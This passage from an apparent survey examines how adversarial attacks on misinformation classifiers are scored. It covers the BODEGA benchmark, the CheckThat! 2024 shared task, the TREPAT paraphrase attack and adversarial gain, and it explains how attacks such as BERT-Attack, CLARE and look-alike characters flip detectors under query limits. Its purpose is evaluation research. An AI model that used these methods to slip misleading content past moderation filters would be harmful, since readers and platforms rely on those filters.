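| Getting a harmful message past the filter | Whether the message survives, for harmful texts only | 126 of 450, or 28% |
| Getting it past the filter and deceiving the reader | Whether the message survives and the reader suspects nothing | 50 of 450, or 11% |

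Asking people for a label isn't quite enough for the second and third aims. Readers can still recognise an advertisement with a garbled product name as spam, but they can't tell which product to buy. The evaluator would do better to ask readers what the sender wants them to do, and compare their answers with those of people who read the original.

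## Benchmarks that combine flips and similarity in one score

Asking people to judge edited texts is slow, so evaluators who rank many attacks usually rely on formulas. They commonly set a minimum similarity and report the flip rate above it. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, the paper behind the BODEGA benchmark for misinformation classifiers, argues that there is no easy way to choose a minimum that guarantees the original label still applies. BODEGA therefore counts every flip, but gives it less weight the more the edit changed the text.

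### How BODEGA scores an edit

The score for one text is a product of three parts:

$$\text{score}(x, x') = \text{Con}(x, x') \times \text{Sem}(x, x') \times \text{Char}(x, x').$$

The confusion score, Con, is 1 if the victim model's decision changed and 0 otherwise. The character score, Char, is the Levenshtein similarity described earlier, $1 - \text{Lev}(x, x') / \max(|x|, |x'|)$.

The semantic score, Sem, comes from BLEURT, a neural network that compares a sentence with a reference and returns a value between about 0 (no similarity) and 1 (identical). Unlike BLEU, it scores a close synonym higher than an unrelated word. Its training data also included contradictions, which should help it detect an inserted "not". BLEURT works on single sentences, so for longer texts the benchmark pairs each sentence with its edited version and averages the results. A serious change to one sentence therefore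 has little effect on the score of a long text. If an attack reverses the meaning of one sentence in a 30-sentence article, and BLEURT gives that sentence 0.2 and the others 1, the semantic score is still 0.97.

The benchmark averages the product over all attacked texts, and failed attacks count as 0.

BODEGA has four tasks, with about 400 attacked texts each. The classifier has to recognise articles from hyperpartisan news sites, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the accompanying Wikipedia evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start with a rumour. The victim models are an LSTM, BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma language model with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In the untargeted version, any change of decision counts, even if it corrects a mistake. The targeted version uses only non-credible texts that the victim model had classified correctly, so its confusion score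 is the rate of flips from non-credible to credible, which is the rate that matters to someone evading a filter.

The paper tested eight attacks. The table shows the best one for each untargeted task, with scores averaged over the victim models and no limit on queries. BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose words that fit the context.

| Task | Best attack | Flip rate | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
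|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Fact checking | BERT-Attack | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

(The semantic and character scores are averages over the flipped texts only.)

Larger victim models weren't consistently harder to attack. In the targeted version, the best attack on fact checking scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma model, but on hyperpartisan news it scored 0.57 against BERT and 0.31 against Gemma. The paper's abstract describes attacks on Gemma as up to 27% "more successful", which is the increase in the combined score on fact checking. This increase doesn't show whether the attack flipped more of Gemma's decisions or needed smaller edits.

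### Two attacks with the same score

Suppose attack A flips 90% of texts, with a semantic score of 0.7 and a character score of 0.6 on each. Attack B flips 50%, with scores of 0.85 and 0.9.

| Attack | Flip rate | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.378 |
| B | 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.383 |

The scores are practically equal, although A flips nearly twice as many texts and B's edits are much closer to the originals. To see what the number leaves out, let $q_i$ be the product of the semantic and character scores for a flipped text, and 0 for a failure. If $G(q)$ is the share of texts that the attack flipped with a quality of at least $q$, then

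$$\text{BODEGA score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i = \int_0^1 G(q)\, dq.$$

The BODEGA score is therefore the area under a curve like the budget curves described earlier, and very different curves can have the same area. A's curve stays at 90% up to a quality of 0.42 and then drops to zero. B's stays at 50% up to 0.765. An evaluator who requires a quality of 0.3 would prefer A, but one who requires 0.5 would find no acceptable flips from A.

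Such near-ties also occur in the real results. On hyperpartisan news, BAE scored 0.36 and PWWS 0.37, but BAE flipped 60% of the articles with a semantic score of 0.61, while PWWS flipped 79% with a semantic score of 0.48.

The combined score is also easy to mistake for a flip rate. The paper's discussion gives the success of DeepWordBug, the attack that edits characters, as 25% on hyperpartisan news and 26% on fact checking, but these are its BODEGA scores of 0.25 and 0.26. The flip rates in the paper's results table are 33% and 31%.

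Multiplying the parts also means that equal relative gains in any part raise the score equally. Raising the flip rate from 50% to 55% has the same effect as raising the character score from 0.80 to 0.88, because both are 10% gains. An attacker who only needs one post to get through might value these gains quite differently. The paper suggests weighting the parts separately for each kind of text, but notes that finding the right weights would require a study with human annotators.

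### The CheckThat! 2024 shared task

Six teams competed on an extended version of BODEGA in 2024, as part of CheckThat!, an evaluation lab on misinformation at the CLEF conference (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). The organisers added a fifth task, on tweets about COVID-19, and used three victim models: an LSTM, BERT, and a RoBERTa model they had trained to resist BERT-Attack. They revealed the RoBERTa model only a week before the deadline. The official ranking used the average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of task and victim model.

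The organisers also checked whether the edits preserved meaning. For fact checking with the RoBERTa model, they drew 100 successful edits from each team. One participant and one organiser judged each edit, with the differences highlighted, and another organiser settled disagreements. The first two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52.

In the table, every column after the overall score refers to this one combination. The last column is the flip rate multiplied by the share of edits that kept the meaning, which gives an estimate of the rate of valid flips.

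| Team | Overall score | Score here | Semantic score | Flip rate | Kept the meaning | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

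The human judgements almost reverse the ranking. Between the BODEGA scores for this combination and the shares that kept the meaning, the rank correlation is −0.94. Part of this is unfair to the leaders, because the human check ignores failed attacks and SINAI failed on half of the texts. But the two leading teams also come last on valid flips. (MMU_NLP and TurQUaz are too close to separate with 100 edits each.)

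The mismatch between BLEURT and the judges' ratings is a bigger problem here than the multiplication. TextTrojaners got a higher BLEURT score than MMU_NLP (0.84 against 0.78), although the judges found that only 7% of its edits kept the meaning, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's.

Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, describe how the winning team arrived at its entry. They started with BERT-Attack and changed its settings and its way of choosing words. They then added the genetic attack as a fallback for texts that the modified BERT-Attack failed to flip. Next they tried a greedy synonym search with TextFooler as the fallback, and finally CLARE, which masks part of a text and has a language model fill the gap. For fact checking with BERT as the victim model, these steps had the following results:

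| Attack | Flip rate | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack, changed settings | 78% | 0.54 |
| Further modified BERT-Attack, then genetic | 97% | 0.66 |
| Synonym search, then TextFooler | 94% | 0.74 |
| CLARE | 100% | 0.80 |

CLARE was too slow for the news articles and Twitter threads, so the team used the synonym search with TextFooler there. The judges therefore assessed only CLARE's edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues had already found that readers labelled CLARE's edited reviews correctly only 55% of the time.

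Lewoniewski and colleagues reviewed a subset of their own edits and found that about half introduced false information, such as changing "a professional athlete" to "a professional maid". About a quarter negated the original, and only about 15% fully preserved its meaning. They suggest that BLEURT is less sensitive than people and that averaging over sentences hides changes in meaning. The averaging explanation fits the numbers well. For fact checking, BODEGA scores the evidence and the claim separately and averages the two. If the unchanged evidence scores 1 and the altered claim scores 0.64, the semantic score is 0.82, the same as OpenFact's average.

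The team also chose between attacks by comparing their BODEGA scores on the texts the competition used for ranking. This favours attacks that BLEURT overrates.

An earlier manual check had made the score look better. For the original benchmark, the researchers examined 80 of BERT-Attack's edits against the LSTM and found that 82.5% preserved the meaning. But these were the 20 highest-scoring edits for each task, so typical edits probably preserved it less often. Of the 20 for fact checking, 5 changed the meaning substantially. One of these changed a single character in the true claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film, making the year 1987 and the claim false.

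Fact checking is also the hardest case for an automatic measure, because any name or number can decide the label. In a long partisan article, one wrong word rarely changes the overall message, and only 1 of the 20 news edits failed the earlier check. The judges' verdict on OpenFact may therefore be too harsh if applied to its other tasks. The judges may also have been too kind to SINAI, whose attack replaces letters with look-alike characters. Przybyła and colleagues point out that readers might refuse to engage with a message that contains strangely shaped letters, and the assessment didn't measure this.

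### Paraphrases and a limit of 50 queries

A good paraphrase can get a low character score. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) gives the example of a language model turning "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". With the full stop, the original has 69 characters and the Levenshtein distance is 28, so the character score is 0.59. Even if BLEURT scored the two sentences as identical in meaning, the combined score couldn't exceed 0.59. Changing only "rise of" to "surge in" gives a character score of 0.91.

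But a low score for a paraphrase is sometimes fair. SCPN, a 2018 attack that paraphrases whole sentences, flipped 82% of the hyperpartisan news articles in the original benchmark and scored 0.00. Its character score was 0.02, so low that the attack probably returned only a short fragment of each article. SCPN would have looked like one of the strongest attacks by flip rate alone.

The 2024 attack, TREPAT, tries to reduce the penalty for using paraphrases. It splits the text into fragments, has a language model rephrase each one, and compares the results with the original to extract individual changes, such as "discontent" to "unease". A beam search of width 5 then applies these changes one by one, using the victim model's score to decide which versions to keep. A simpler version, TREPAT-simple, submits the complete rephrasings instead.

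Przybyła, McGill and Saggion limited every attack to 50 queries per text because they estimate that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. Each cell shows the BODEGA score of the better TREPAT version, then the score of the best older attack.

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
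| Fact checking | 0.52 / 0.25 | 0.38 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| Rumours | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.15 / 0.05 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.13 |

TREPAT has the best score in 15 of the 16 cells, including one tie. Its lead is largest on the longer texts, because the older attacks run out of queries. In the original benchmark, BERT-Attack scored 0.60 against BERT on hyperpartisan news, using an average of 648 queries. With a limit of 50 queries it scored 0, because these articles average 709 words and it uses one query per word to rank the words. In a separate comparison of query limits from 10 to 250, TREPAT led up to 100, and the attack by TextTrojaners did better at 250.

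In the propaganda results, the character score reverses the order of two attacks on Gemma 7B. TREPAT-simple flipped 75% of the sentences but had a combined score of only 0.16, while BERT-Attack flipped 36% and scored 0.25. Without the character score, TREPAT-simple would score about 0.31 and BERT-Attack about 0.27. But TREPAT-simple's semantic score was only 0.41, so many of its rephrasings had probably lost the meaning too.

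One of TREPAT's wins may be an artefact. On hyperpartisan news with Gemma 2B as the victim, a version of BERT-Attack without the ranking step flipped 28% of the articles and changed 0.4% of the characters, while TREPAT-simple flipped 22.5% and changed 1.8%. BERT-Attack lost only because its semantic score was 0.67, compared with 0.91 for TREPAT-simple. Its word changes probably don't explain that gap, since they amount to around 15 characters in an average article, or perhaps three words. Even if three sentences in a 30-sentence article scored 0 on BLEURT, the average would still be about 0.9. Formatting is a likelier cause, because many attack programs don't preserve capital letters and spacing, and although BODEGA's scoring is supposed to ignore this, it may not do so completely. With a semantic score of 0.91, BERT-Attack would have scored 0.25 overall and beaten TREPAT-simple.

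Two linguists compared TREPAT's edits with those of the best older attack on 350 texts, without knowing which attack had made each edit. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's edit as closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They also favoured TREPAT for naturalness on three tasks, but on fact checking they preferred its edits only 40% of the time. These are relative preferences, so they don't show how many of the flips were valid.

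### Adversarial gain

A ratio is another way to combine flips and similarity. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, borrow the idea from control theory, where the gain of a system measures how strongly its output responds to a change in its input:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{D_{\text{out}}(f(x), f(x'))}{D_{\text{in}}(x, x')}.$$

For a classifier, the output distance $D_{\text{out}}$ can be 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, or it can measure how far the label probabilities moved. The input distance $D_{\text{in}}$ can be the number of changed words or the distance between two sentence vectors. The formula doesn't need a limit on the edit, since a large edit reduces the gain. It also works for models that write text, where there is no label to flip. Henderson and colleagues judge whether a gain is unusually high by comparing it with the gain between pairs of unedited texts.

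The ratio's weakness is that it is highest when the input distance, its denominator, barely reflects an edit. In one example, an attack on a summarisation model replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel". The sentence vectors hardly changed, so the input distance was 0.00 to two decimals, while the output distance was 0.46 and the gain was 4,693.82. The researchers had added a small constant, apparently 0.0001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant almost entirely determined the result. With a constant of 0.001, the gain would have been about ten times smaller.

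A few very large values can dominate an average. Henderson and colleagues tested HotFlip on film review sentences. When they measured distance with sentence vectors, the average gain was 13.75, with a confidence interval from −1.93 to 25.32, even though gain is a ratio of two distances and can't be negative. When they measured distance by counting changed words, the average was 0.121, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.127.

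The BODEGA score avoids this problem because no text can contribute more than 1. Suppose a third attack, C, flips only 1% of texts, but with an input distance of 0.001, giving it an average gain of 10. If the input distance is 1 minus the semantic score, attacks A and B from the earlier example have average gains of 3.0 and 3.3, so C would rank first on average gain. Its BODEGA score would be at most 0.01.

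Counting words prevents these extremes, because every edit changes at least one word and the gain from a flip can't exceed 1. Different attacks can still get the same score. An attack that flips 10% of texts by changing one word has an average gain of 0.1, and so does an attack that flips 50% by changing five words.
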